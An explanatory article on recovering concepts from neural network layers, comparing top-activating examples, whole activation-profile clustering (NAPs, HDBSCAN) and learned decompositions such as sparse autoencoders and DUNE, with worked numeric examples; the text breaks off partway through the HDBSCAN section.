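# Recovering layer-wide concepts in neural networks from top activations, whole activation profiles and learned dictionaries

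## What a layer's activations are, and what counts as a layer-wide concept

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and computes a new list, called the layer's activations. Each activation comes from a unit, which is a neuron in a dense layer or a channel in a convolutional layer, where the same small detector runs at every position of an image. Training adjusts the network to produce the right final output, but nobody specifies what the intermediate activations should represent. Interpretability research tries to work that out afterwards.

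*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a "distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that one can identify across different contexts. Examples include "a dog", "the colour red" and pieces of information for which people have no word. Sometimes a single unit in a network tracks a concept so closely that researchers name the unit after it. A layer-wide concept, which is harder to identify, is a property of inputs that shows in the joint activity of many units and need not show in any one of them. There is some evidence that joint activity matters. *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, a survey by Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), describes work by Fong and colleagues in which a weighted combination of channels represented a concept better than a single channel did.

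### One table, read two ways

Suppose a layer has four units, which respond to stripes, legs, grass and sky, and six images go through it. The numbers are invented.

| Input | Stripes | Legs | Grass | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra A | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Zebra B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Zebra C | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Striped shirt | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Table | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lawn | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

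Each row is the activation profile of one input, the vector of values of all the layer's units. For a language model, a row usually represents one token (a word or piece of a word) in its context. Real tables have many more columns than this one and can have millions of rows.

Top-activation methods look for the highest values in each column. The top example for stripes is the shirt, for legs the table, and for grass and sky the lawn. No zebra is the top example for any unit, so a researcher who looked at one image per unit would not learn that half the images show zebras. Profile methods compare whole rows, which makes the zebras easy to spot because their three rows are so similar. *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)* (Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski, 2022) argues for comparing rows with a similar example, in which the features animal, legs and stripes may together form a zebra concept.

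The example is a bit unfair to the column readers, because nobody who uses top activations stops at one image. The top three examples for stripes are the shirt, zebra A and zebra C. Two of the top three are zebras in every column, which an attentive researcher would notice. But three examples are half of this six-row dataset, and among a thousand striped shirts the zebras would rank far down. The shirt is better evidence than any zebra that the first unit responds to stripes, because it has stripes and nothing else.

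### Measuring how alike two rows are

Euclidean distance is ordinary straight-line distance. Subtract one row from the other unit by unit, square the differences, add them up and take the square root:

d(a, b) = √( Σᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ)² )

Zebras A and B differ by 0.1 on three units and are equal on the sky unit, so the distance between them is √0.03, or 0.17. Zebra A is √0.71, or 0.84, from the shirt, 0.95 from the table and 1.09 from the lawn.

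Cosine similarity looks at the angle between two rows and ignores their lengths. Multiply the rows unit by unit, add up the products, and divide by the product of the two lengths:

cos(a, b) = Σᵢ aᵢbᵢ / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

A cosine similarity of 1 means that two profiles point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are at a right angle. Zebras A and B score 0.99, while zebra A and the shirt score 0.66, so cosine similarity and Euclidean distance agree on this table. Unlike Euclidean distance, cosine similarity ignores a profile's overall strength. If a washed-out photograph had zebra A's profile with every value halved, its cosine similarity to zebra A would be exactly 1, but its Euclidean distance from zebra A would be 0.53, three times the distance between zebras A and B.

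The right measure depends on whether magnitude carries meaning, which is an assumption about the network. Rumbelow (2026), in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, picks cosine as a natural first choice because the working assumption in the literature is that features are directions, so angle should matter rather than magnitude.

Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance can both mislead when applied to raw activations. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, carry a running vector called the residual stream, to which each component adds its output. Rumbelow points out that activations there share a large common offset from the origin. Adding 10 to every number in the zebra table shows the effect of such an offset: the cosine similarity of zebra A and the shirt rises from 0.66 to 0.999, almost as high as that of two zebras. Rumbelow therefore subtracts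 a centre before measuring angles. Euclidean distance is unaffected by a common offset but depends on the scale of each unit. If the stripes unit ran from 0 to 10 while the others ran from 0 to 1, stripes would supply 94% of the squared distance between zebra A and the shirt. Bäuerle and colleagues therefore divide each unit by its largest absolute value over the dataset, which leaves zero at zero. Treating all units as equally important in this way is a convention, but a unit's raw range is a poor guide to how much it matters, because the next layer's weights can stretch or shrink it.

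### Three things called a "full distribution"

Critics of top activations often recommend using the whole distribution of activation values. The phrase has at least three meanings in this literature.

The full distribution can mean **one unit's values over all inputs**, which is a column of the table drawn as a histogram. For stripes, the values are 0.7, 0.6, 0.7, 1, 0 and 0. Top-activating examples come from the far right of that histogram, so a researcher who wants the full distribution will also sample the middle and left.

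"Activation distribution" can mean **one input's values over all units**, which is a row of the activation matrix. Bäuerle and colleagues use it this way when they write of taking "the entire activation distribution" into account, since they treat activations as a distribution over the layer's units. "Activation profile" is a less ambiguous name.

The remaining sense, **a channel's values over the positions of one image**, arises only in layers that keep spatial information. The essay *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* pictures the output of such a layer as a cube, with two axes for position in the image and one for the channel. Each cell of the zebra table would then hold a whole grid of numbers, which has to be condensed. Bäuerle and colleagues compare four summaries: the maximum, the minimum with the maximum, the mean, and the mean with the standard deviation. The choice matters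 because a channel with values (1, 0, 0, 0) over four positions and one with 0.25 at all four have the same mean but different maxima (1 and 0.25) and standard deviations (0.43 and 0). Tuononen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Neural Activation Patterns for Layer-Level Concept Discovery in Neural Network-Based Receivers*, keep much more of the grid. They estimate a smooth density of each channel's values over positions, sample the curve at fixed points, and join the samples from all channels into one long row, which they call a "full-layer activation distribution".

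The criticism that using top activations "ignores most of the distribution" can therefore mean two things. It may mean that the method skips the rest of the column, which can be fixed by sampling more of it. It may also mean that the method skips the other columns, in which case more sampling within one column won't help.

### Polysemantic units and superposition

The four units in the table are tidier than many real units, which are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) makes "unrelated" part of the definition. The stripes unit fires for zebras and shirts but isn't polysemantic, because both have stripes. The standard example, from *Zoom In* by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, is a unit in a vision network that fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. AISafety.info's *What are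 polysemantic neurons* explains that, as far as anyone can tell, cats and cars share no underlying feature that would account for this. Barez and colleagues also require that changing the unit's activation changes the network's behaviour with respect to both concepts. Language models have polysemantic units too. The Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites work by Geva and colleagues in which the units of a small language model fired on 3.6 identifiable patterns on average.

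One explanation is superposition, the idea that a layer represents more features than it has units. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) assumes that each feature i has its own direction Wᵢ in activation space, and that a profile is the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where xᵢ is the strength of feature i in the input. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but exponentially many that are nearly at right angles, and a network can use these if it tolerates a little interference.

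Elhage and colleagues showed this in small networks trained to store five features in two dimensions. When most features were present in most inputs, the network stored only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When features were absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength produces a false reading of 0.31 on each neighbour. This interference is tolerable if the features seldom occur together. With two units for five features, at least one unit has to respond to more than one feature, so superposition also produces polysemantic units.

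A layer can have polysemantic units without superposition. If two features are stored in two units, with each feature at 45 degrees to both axes, both units respond to both features even though there are enough units for each feature to have its own. Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Lecomte and colleagues that polysemantic units can arise even when units are plentiful, and they describe superposition in large language models as a hypothesis rather than an established fact.

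A more basic worry about reading columns is that they may not be special at all. Elhage and colleagues say that a layer has a privileged basis when something in the architecture, such as a nonlinear function applied to each unit separately, singles out the unit axes. Nothing in the architecture does this for the residual stream. One could rotate the whole space, undo the rotation in the weights that read from it, and get a network with identical outputs and completely different columns. The rotation would preserve every distance and angle between rows.

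### A group, a direction or a region

Methods that all promise to find "concepts" can be looking for different kinds of object.

For Bäuerle and colleagues, a concept corresponds to a **group of inputs**. Ideally, the group would contain every input with the property and no others. In practice, they use clusters of inputs with similar profiles, which they call neural activation patterns. In the table, the group is zebras A, B and C, and a person names it "zebra" after looking at its members. A striped deckchair on a lawn might well produce a profile close to zebra A's and join the group. "Striped things with legs on grass" would then be a better name.

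On another account, a concept is a **direction** in activation space, and an input has more of the concept the further its profile extends in that direction. The older way to find the direction requires labeled inputs. For example, researchers collect the activations of inputs with and without stripes, train a linear classifier to separate them, and take the vector perpendicular to the boundary. *Concept Activation Regions* (2022) describes this concept activation vector as pointing in the direction in which the presence of the concept increases. *Concept Boundary Vectors* (2024) connects directions to groups of inputs. It represents a concept at a layer as the set of activations of all inputs that contain the concept, and derives the vector from two such sets.

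A cruder version works on the zebra table. Subtracting the average of the three other rows from the average zebra row gives roughly (0.33, 0.30, 0.23, 0). Multiplying each row by this vector, unit by unit, and adding up the products gives scores of 0.53 to 0.55 for the zebras, 0.33 for the shirt, 0.30 for the table and 0.23 for the lawn. The zebras are therefore the top-activating examples of this direction, although they aren't the top examples of any single unit. But finding the direction this way required knowing in advance which rows were zebras.

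Directions, unlike groups, can be added together. The LessWrong post *Unsupervised feature discovery via simple clustering* contrasts clustering, which aggregates activations that lie close together, with sparse autoencoders, which decompose them. Sparse autoencoders are small networks trained to rebuild each profile from a few learned directions. Decomposition may describe zebra A without a zebra concept, as 0.7 of stripes, 0.6 of legs, 0.5 of grass and a trace of sky.

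Finally, a concept can be a **region** of activation space. Unlike a group, a region also covers profiles no one has yet observed. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines a human concept as a set of points in activation space and examines which combinations of units pick it out. One unit's active region may be too broad, and a region that fixes the state of every unit may be too small. In the zebra table, a combination of two units works, because stripes and legs are active together only for the three zebras. Rumbelow draws regions around observed activations, called exemplars, and assigns each new profile to the nearest one. This method treats an activation near two exemplars as close to both, without claiming that it is their sum.

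*From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) describes a profile by the centre of its region plus an offset along a few local directions. The zebras' centre is about (0.67, 0.63, 0.57, 0.13), and zebra A differs from it mainly in having less grass. The paper's results suggest that a broad concept, such as emotions, may span several neighbouring regions.

Researchers who rely on top activations hold that the inputs that excite a unit most are the clearest evidence of what it detects. Those who work with whole profiles hold that a layer can mark a property by a combination of moderate values, so inputs with similar profiles should be examined together. Those who learn dictionaries hold that each profile is a sum of several features, drawn from a set that is often larger than the number of units in the layer. In their view, one must recover the directions of those features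 before one can interpret either individual units or whole profiles.

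## Describing units by the inputs that activate them most

The most direct way to find out what a unit detects is to look at the inputs that activate it most. If the nine photographs with the highest activations all show crosswalks, a researcher labels the unit "crosswalk".

Top-activating examples take little compute to find. A network computes the activations of all its units whenever it processes an input, so one run through a dataset yields examples for every unit. The examples are also real inputs, so they show how each unit responds to the kind of data the network normally processes.

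The best argument for using the top activations is that superposition mixes the unit's own feature with others least there. Suppose a unit responds at strength 1 to stripes and, through interference, at strength 0.3 to each of four other features. An activation of 0.3 is ambiguous, since it could come from faint stripes or from any one of the other four at full strength. To reach 0.9 without stripes, an input needs at least three of the others at once. If each feature appears in 1% of inputs, independently of the rest, that happens in about four of every million inputs, while stripes appear in ten thousand. The argument only holds if the unit has one dominant feature, because a unit that responds equally to cats and cars will have both among its top activations.

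The argument also assumes that single units are worth interpreting. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) tested whether units are easier to interpret than random linear combinations of units. If the unit axes were arbitrary, the two should be equally interpretable. The extended paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), concludes that units in vision networks are significantly more interpretable than an arbitrary set of axes would be. This is good evidence for convolutional networks, but it doesn't carry over to a transformer's residual stream, which has no privileged basis.

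### Finding the top examples

A researcher runs a dataset through the network, records the unit's activation for every input, sorts the inputs by that value and keeps the top few. A channel produces a grid of values for each image, which the researcher must reduce to one number before sorting. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) uses the average over all positions. The average favours images in which the pattern covers a large area, such as a brick wall, while the maximum favours images in which it appears strongly, even if only in one corner. For text, researchers usually rank tokens and display each one with the words around it.

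The list can only include inputs from the dataset. If the dataset is a collection of street scenes, a unit that detects scuba divers will still have nine top examples, perhaps images with a lot of blue, and a researcher cannot tell from the list that images of scuba divers are missing.

### Synthesising an input

A row of dog photographs also doesn't show whether a unit responds to the eyes or to the whole face, because the two nearly always appear together. Feature visualization is meant to separate them by building an image from scratch. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert popularised it with *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article about the image classifier GoogLeNet (Inception V1).

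The procedure starts from random noise. The researcher runs the noise through the network and computes the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to the pixels, which indicates whether making each pixel brighter or darker would raise the activation. A small change to all the pixels in that direction gives a new image, and the process repeats:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + η ∇ₓ aₖ(xₜ)

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, aₖ is the activation of unit k and η is the step size.

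Without further constraints, an image optimised to activate a unit tends to look like noise. *Learned Features*, a textbook chapter, lists some remedies: jittering, rotating or scaling the image before each optimisation step, penalising differences between neighbouring pixels, and using a generative network to keep the image natural-looking. These make the image clearer, but they also make it harder to know how much of it comes from the unit and how much from the remedies. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) raise this worry in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* and add that describing a function generally takes more than knowing where its maximum lies.

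### Naming units automatically

GoogLeNet has roughly seven thousand units, too many to study by hand. Bau and colleagues automated the naming of units with Broden, a dataset in which each pixel is labelled with concepts such as objects, parts, textures and colours. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) describes the steps.

For each channel k, Network Dissection finds the threshold that only the top 0.5% of the channel's activations exceed. It enlarges the channel's activation map to the size of the labelled image x and marks every pixel above the threshold, which gives a mask Mₖ(x). The pixels labelled with concept c form another mask, L_c(x). The score, called intersection over union, is the area the masks share divided by the area that either one covers, with both areas summed over the whole dataset:

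IoU(k, c) = Σₓ |Mₖ(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σₓ |Mₖ(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

If a channel's mask covers 1,000 pixels, the label covers 3,000 and they share 400, the union is 3,600 pixels and the score is 400/3,600, or about 0.11. Bau and colleagues count the channel as a detector of the concept if the score exceeds 0.04.

That cut-off is stricter than it looks, because the 0.5% rule keeps scores low. If sky covers 10% of all the pixels in the dataset, a channel whose mask lies entirely within the sky covers at most 0.5% of the pixels, so its score can't exceed 0.05. If a concept covers more than 12.5% of the pixels, no channel can pass. The method is therefore better suited to small things than to backgrounds.

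Oikarinen and Weng's method needs no labelled pixels. It relies on CLIP, an image network and a text network trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors.

1. Compute CLIP's vectors for a set of images and a list of candidate words, and multiply every image vector with every word vector. The resulting table has one column per word, with a number for how well the word fits each image.
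2. Record the unit's average activation on every image.
3. Choose the word whose column best matches the unit's activations.

The definition of "best matches" matters a great deal. Oikarinen and Weng compared several rules on the final layer of an image classifier, where the right name for each unit is the name of its class. Cosine similarity over all images gave the right name for 10% of units, averaged over four image sets. The best rule gave it for 77%. That rule uses only the 100 images that activate the unit most, and it subtracts a penalty for words that fit the top images of many units. Oikarinen and Weng suspect that cosine similarity does badly because it gives too much weight to images that hardly activate the unit.

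This is evidence for describing units by their top activations, but the test favours that method because training pushes a final-layer unit to give its highest values to one class. Training does not do this for units in the middle of a network. For 500 randomly chosen units, human raters found CLIP-Dissect's descriptions a good match 65.5% of the time.

CLIP-Dissect can also label some units correctly when the image collection doesn't contain the concept they detect. Using a collection with no dogs, it gave the correct breed for 46 of 118 dog-breed units, because CLIP can match the top images to a breed that they share something with but don't show.

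A name that fits a unit's top examples is still a hypothesis. In *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023) tested such names on new images. For each of the 64 units in one layer of a scene classifier, they collected the images that drove the unit to at least 80% of its maximum activation and those that left it at 20% or less. A reasoning program then searched about two million categories derived from Wikipedia for one that separated the two sets. For one unit, the program returned "crosswalk". The researchers downloaded new pictures of crosswalks, and 89% of them drove the unit above the 80% mark, compared with 29% of the pictures downloaded for other labels.

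Other labels did much worse. "Plank, casserole" almost perfectly separated the images that activated one unit strongly from those that activated it weakly, yet fewer than 4% of new images for that label activated the unit above the threshold. Dalal and colleagues confirmed 20 labels in total, but their criterion did not account for how a unit responded to other images. One unit with the confirmed label "road" passed the threshold on every new picture of a road but also on 74% of the pictures for other labels, so its label is accurate but leaves out most of what activates it.

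### Explanations written by a language model

A single word often isn't enough to describe a unit, especially in a language model. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write the explanations. In this method, an "explainer" model receives passages of text with the unit's activation on each token, then writes a short description of what the unit fires on (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024, *Automated Interpretability*).

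A plausible explanation is easy to write, so Bills and colleagues also needed a way to score it. They gave a model the explanation, but not the real activations, and had it predict the unit's activation on each token of a text. If the explanation is "words to do with the sea", the model should predict high values for "harbour" and "anchor" and low values for "invoice". The closer the predictions are to the real activations, the higher the score. The score drops if the explanation is so broad that it predicts activation on tokens where the unit is inactive, or so narrow that it misses tokens where the unit is active.

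OpenAI released GPT-4's explanations for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. OpenAI reported that the vast majority scored poorly and that GPT-4's explanations were worse than humans'. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applies a stricter standard, under which a unit that represents a concept should activate on all texts that refer to the concept and on no others. Even GPT-4's most confident explanations had high error rates. The paper also treats each explanation as a claim that the unit has a causal role in how the model handles the concept, and finds little support for that claim.

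OpenAI's attempts to raise the scores suggest that both the explainer and the units are responsible for the low ones. Scores rose with more capable explainers, and when GPT-4 was asked for possible counterexamples and allowed to revise its explanation. They also rose when the explained model was trained with a different activation function, which changes the units themselves. A current model would probably write better explanations than GPT-4, but no explainer can find a neat phrase for a unit with three unrelated triggers.

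### Can people predict a unit from its top examples?

If top examples explain a unit, people who have seen them should be able to predict how it will respond to new inputs. A group in Tübingen tested this in three studies.

Borowski and colleagues showed people images that activated a channel of GoogLeNet very strongly or very weakly. The participants, 10 in one experiment and 23 in another, then saw two new photographs, one from each end of the range, and had to pick the one that activated the channel strongly. They were right 92% of the time after seeing real photographs and 82% of the time after seeing feature visualizations, while chance accuracy was 50%. Experience with neural networks made no significant difference, but accuracy fell to 73% for photographs and 65% for visualizations when participants had seen only a single image.

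In 2021, Zimmermann and colleagues set a harder task, because participants had to judge what caused a unit to activate. The researchers took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a different part covered by a square in that part's average colour. One square was placed to reduce the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the unit more. The data came from 323 crowd workers and two of the researchers, who served as experts.

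People who had seen no examples got 60% right. Feature visualizations raised this to 67%, and real photographs did about as well. Simply choosing the copy in which the main object remained visible would have scored 63%. Top examples seem to be much better at showing what kind of image activates a unit than at showing which part of the image matters. Feature visualization was promoted as a way to isolate the cause, but it has no advantage over photographs here.

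*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the two-photograph choice task on a much larger scale, collecting more than 130,000 responses for 767 randomly chosen units from nine networks. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to one with 89 million. People who had seen real top examples chose correctly about 80% of the time for every network, and none of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet.

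These percentages overstate how often people knew the answer, because guessing is right half the time. If people either know the answer or guess at random, 80% correct means that they know it 60% of the time. The 92% in the first study becomes 84%, and the 67% in the occlusion study becomes 34%, compared with 20% for people who saw no examples. The test photographs in the main experiments also came from the extremes of each unit's activation range, and accuracy dropped sharply when Zimmermann and colleagues used less extreme ones in 2023.

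The experiments' measurements of particular networks are now mostly of historical interest, but their designs remain useful. Testing every unit in GoogLeNet costs around $25,000, according to the 2023 study. More recent work uses models as judges. In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) showed three vision-language models pairs of grids, each containing nine top-activating images, and asked which grid was more coherent. They showed each model every pair twice, swapping the grids the second time in case it favoured one side. Comparing twelve methods took 19,800 presentations per model.

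Coherence is an easier test than prediction, because nine pictures of dogs are coherent even if the unit also fires on half the other images. Bağcı and colleagues therefore added a measure closer to the Tübingen experiments. They pick the single concept that best explains a unit, use a separate model to estimate how strongly that concept is present in held-out images, and correlate the resulting predictions with the unit's activations. For the original units of DINOv2, a vision transformer, the average correlation was only 0.10.

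### Splitting a polysemantic unit

When a unit's top examples fall into unrelated groups, separating the groups by eye is slow and subjective. In *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023) separate them using the responses of the other units in the layer. Apples and football pitches may activate one unit equally, but the other units will respond to them quite differently.

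One method takes the 100 images that activate a unit most and computes the whole layer's activation profile for each, averaging every channel over the image. It then clusters the profiles by Euclidean distance, merging nearby images and groups until the remaining groups are too far apart. K-means then sorts the images into the same number of clusters, which makes it easy to remove the outliers. The method averages the profiles in each remaining cluster and scales the average to length 1 to get a concept vector, which usually involves many units.

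The main example is unit 35 in a late, 2,048-channel layer of Inception V3. Its top images were mostly of apples and sports, and the method produced one vector for each subject. When the researchers searched the dataset for the images furthest along each vector, they found apples for one and sports scenes for the other. The method kept unit 16, which responds to elliptical shapes, as a single concept. Unit 1 responds to underwater scenes, and whether the method splits it into scuba divers and general underwater views depends on the distance at which merging stops. The data don't determine the right distance, so the number of concepts in a unit is partly the researcher's choice.

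Eight people then tried to spot an intruder among images from one concept vector, and every answer was correct. This is encouraging, but each person answered only four questions. For unit 35, removing outliers and small clusters left only 52 of the top 100 images, so the two vectors describe about half of even the unit's strongest responses.

A concept vector describes the network but doesn't change it. DUNE, the method of Bağcı and colleagues, replaces the unit with several subunits that add up to it exactly. It also begins with the strongest activations, but it groups them by what caused them in the previous layer. Before any nonlinear function, a unit's activation is a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations plus a constant. The contribution of each earlier unit j is therefore

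cⱼ = Wⱼ qⱼ

where qⱼ is the earlier unit's activation and Wⱼ is the weight that connects it to the unit in question. DUNE scales each list of contributions to the same length and clusters the lists with HDBSCAN, a density-based algorithm that determines the number of clusters itself and leaves ambiguous points out.

Suppose a unit fires for dogs and violins and has a weight of 1 from each of three earlier units, which detect fur, varnished wood and sharp edges. Fur contributes heavily in the dog cluster and wood in the violin cluster, while edges contribute equally in both. DUNE gives the fur weight to a dog subunit and the wood weight to a violin subunit, and splits the edge weight in half:

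| | Fur | Wood | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog subunit | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Violin subunit | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Original unit | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A dog picture with fur at 0.9 and edges at 0.3 activates the dog subunit at 1.05 and the violin subunit at 0.15. These add up to 1.2, the activation of the original unit.

Dividing the weights into subunits left DINOv2's classification accuracy unchanged at 84.3%, whereas the sparse autoencoders and other learned decompositions in the comparison lowered it by up to seven percentage points. Any division of the weights, even a random one, would preserve accuracy as long as the parts add up to the original weights. The unchanged accuracy therefore means the method is safe to use, but it is not evidence that the subunits correspond to concepts.

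The evidence for that comes from other measures. The average similarity among a unit's top 100 images, measured by the network's own profiles, was 36% for the original units, 57% for the best sparse autoencoder and 65% for the subunits. The correlation between a single concept and the activations rose from 0.10 for the original units to 0.34 for the subunits, about the same as for the best sparse autoencoder, but a correlation of 0.34 still leaves close to 90% of the variation unexplained. The three judges preferred DUNE's subunits in 67% of comparisons, but they preferred an older matrix-factorisation method, which reconstructs the activations badly, in 78%.

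Bağcı and colleagues also tested the effect of suppressing subunits. They asked an image-captioning model whether a picture contained a particular object, such as a cake, and suppressed the subunits that contributed most to a "yes". At several levels of suppression, the model's captions dropped the target object and kept more of the other objects than when the researchers suppressed the original units or autoencoder features. This is stronger evidence than coherent pictures because it shows that the subunits affect what the model does.

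DUNE splits each unit separately, so a layer-wide concept may be spread across dozens of subunits from different units. Someone still has to notice that these subunits belong together.

O'Mahony and colleagues compare activation profiles across the whole layer, and DUNE compares contributions from the whole previous layer. But both repairs compare only the inputs that activate a single unit most. Zebras that rank below a thousand striped shirts on the stripes unit would be left out of the clustering.

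## Clustering images by their whole activation profile

Bäuerle and colleagues cluster every image in a dataset by its whole activation profile, rather than starting from the images that most strongly activate any one unit. They argue that a layer can use any combination of its units, so describing units one at a time misses whatever the layer expresses only in combination. Images with similar profiles are images the layer treats alike, and what they have in common is a clue to what the layer has learned. Looking for these similarities is reasonable because later layers receive only the earlier layer's output, so if that output is nearly the same for two images, the rest of the network can hardly distinguish them.

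Bäuerle and colleagues offer these groups as a complement to top-activating examples, but they advise against relying on top examples to describe a whole layer.

### Forerunners

In 2015, Jianyu Wang and colleagues proposed that populations of channels, rather than single filters, represent the parts of objects. They clustered the responses of all the channels at individual image positions, called the clusters "visual concepts", and used each one to detect object parts. The clusters detected parts better than single filters did in a direct comparison, which covered only parts that people have names for.

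Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, tried to map a whole layer of GoogLeNet. They compared units to letters and common combinations of units to words, because a list of 26 letters gives little idea of what English can express. They made each map, or atlas, in four steps.

1. Run one million ImageNet images through the network and record, for each image, the values of all the channels at one randomly chosen position.
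2. Place the million profiles on a flat map with UMAP, an algorithm that tries to keep similar points close together.
3. Lay a grid over the map and average the profiles in each cell.
4. Synthesise an image for each average, using feature visualization aimed at a whole profile instead of a single unit.

In the atlas of a middle layer, animal heads gradually change into fur, then into legs and the ground under them, then into beaches and water. Sand and water occupy separate areas in this atlas, and both contribute to the "sandbar" classification, while a later layer combines them in a single area.

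Carter and colleagues also used the atlas to predict mistakes. One cell that counted towards "great white shark" looked like the red stitching on a baseball, perhaps because stitching resembles white teeth in a pink mouth. When they pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the network classified it as a great white shark. They tested ten such patches on 1,000 images each, and about two images in five switched to the predicted class. They also compared each patch with a patch of random noise, in case it worked only by covering the original animal. They picked the patches by hand and tested only one network. Even so, this is better evidence than a tidy map, because the layer's joint activity helped them predict how the network would behave on altered images.

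The weakness of an atlas is that it reduces a layer's activations, which may have 512 dimensions, to two, and so discards a great deal of information. Different UMAP settings can also give a different map, and a badly chosen grid size can hide features through averaging. Carter and colleagues tried clustering the profiles instead, with k-means and other algorithms, but found the images synthesised from the cluster centres less interpretable. That judgement was subjective and concerned synthesised images. Bäuerle and colleagues cluster the full profiles and show the real images in each cluster, so their method doesn't need cluster centres that produce interpretable images.

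### Making the profiles comparable

The NAP method needs a trained network and a set of inputs, but no labels or retraining. It first runs the inputs through the network and records the chosen layer's output.

Directly comparing the grids of values from a convolutional layer's channels would separate a photograph with a zebra on the left from one with the same zebra on the right. Bäuerle and colleagues therefore summarize each grid in one of four ways that don't depend on position, each with its own weakness.

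| Summary | What it measures | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Peak strength of the feature | One small bright spot can decide the value |
| Minimum and maximum | Range, including negative values | The minimum is often zero and adds little |
| Mean | Total amount of the feature | One strong spot can look like a weak response everywhere |
| Mean and standard deviation | Amount and spread | Profiles become twice as long |

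Bäuerle and colleagues next divide each unit's activations by their largest absolute value over the dataset. They avoid the more common practice of subtracting each unit's average first, because they take zero to mean that a feature is absent and a negative value to mean that an opposite feature is present. Subtracting the average would shift these values and lose both meanings.

In the zebra table, the stripes, legs and grass units already have a maximum of 1, so only the sky unit changes. Dividing by its maximum of 0.4 raises the sky values of zebras A and C from 0.1 and 0.2 to 0.25 and 0.5, which increases the distance between the two animals from 0.14 to 0.27. The zebras still group together, since the closest other image to any of them is the shirt, at 0.87 from zebra A.

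Each unit's scale depends on a single image, which is a little odd in a method meant to look beyond the strongest activations. If one unusual photograph raised the sky unit's activation to 4, every other sky value would shrink to a tenth of its normalised size, and the unit would hardly affect the clustering.

### How HDBSCAN finds groups

K-means is the best-known way to cluster points. The user chooses a number of clusters, k, and the algorithm assigns every point to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats. Bäuerle and colleagues rejected it because nobody knows in advance how many concepts a layer has. McInnes and Healy (2017) caution in *Accelerated Hierarchical Density Clustering* that k-means also puts every point in some cluster, even a point that belongs nowhere, and implicitly assumes that the clusters have a Gaussian shape.

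Density-based algorithms instead group points in crowded areas separated by sparse ones, and can leave stray points ungrouped. DBSCAN, an older algorithm of this kind, needs a density setting, and Bäuerle and colleagues found that the right setting varies between networks and datasets. They chose HDBSCAN, which Campello, Moulavi and Sander developed. In effect, it tries every density setting and keeps the groups that persist across a wide range.

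It first estimates how crowded each point's surroundings are. The core distance of a point is the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, where k is now a number of neighbours, and it is small in a crowd and large in empty space. The algorithm then replaces the ordinary distance d(a, b) with the mutual reachability distance:

m(a, b) = max( core(a), core(b), d(a, b) )

Two points in a dense region stay roughly the same distance apart, while an isolated point moves farther from all the others. According to the documentation of hdbscan, the Python library that Bäuerle and colleagues used, this step is meant to keep a single stray point between two groups from linking them into one.

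Next, the algorithm links every pair of points, then removes the links in order, longest first. Suppose we add three photographs of horses on grass to the zebra table, with the profiles (0.1, 0.6, 0.6, 0.1), (0.1, 0.7, 0.6, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.6, 0.7, 0.1). We normalise the sky unit as before, set k to 2, and require at least three images in a cluster.

| Longest link allowed falls below | What happens |
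|---|---|
| 1.05 | The lawn loses its last link |
| 1.03 | The shirt loses its last link |
| 0.77 | The table loses its last link |
| 0.50 | The zebras and the horses separate |
| 0.29 | The zebras come apart |
| 0.14 | The horses come apart |

HDBSCAN does not count the lawn dropping out as a split, because one image is too small to be a cluster. The larger group continues without it. The separation at 0.50 leaves two groups of three, so it counts as a split, and the groups become two branches of a cluster tree. Neither branch splits again, so both are leaves. The lawn, the shirt and the table are unclustered inputs.

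Without the horses, the six original images would never produce a true split. By default, the HDBSCAN library doesn't return the whole dataset as a single cluster, so it would leave all six images unclustered, including the zebras.

A cluster's persistence, which the library's documentation calls stability, measures how long it survives. The algorithm works with λ = 1/distance, so that λ rises as the links get shorter, and adds up how long each member p stays:

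S(C) = Σₚ (λₚ − λ_birth)

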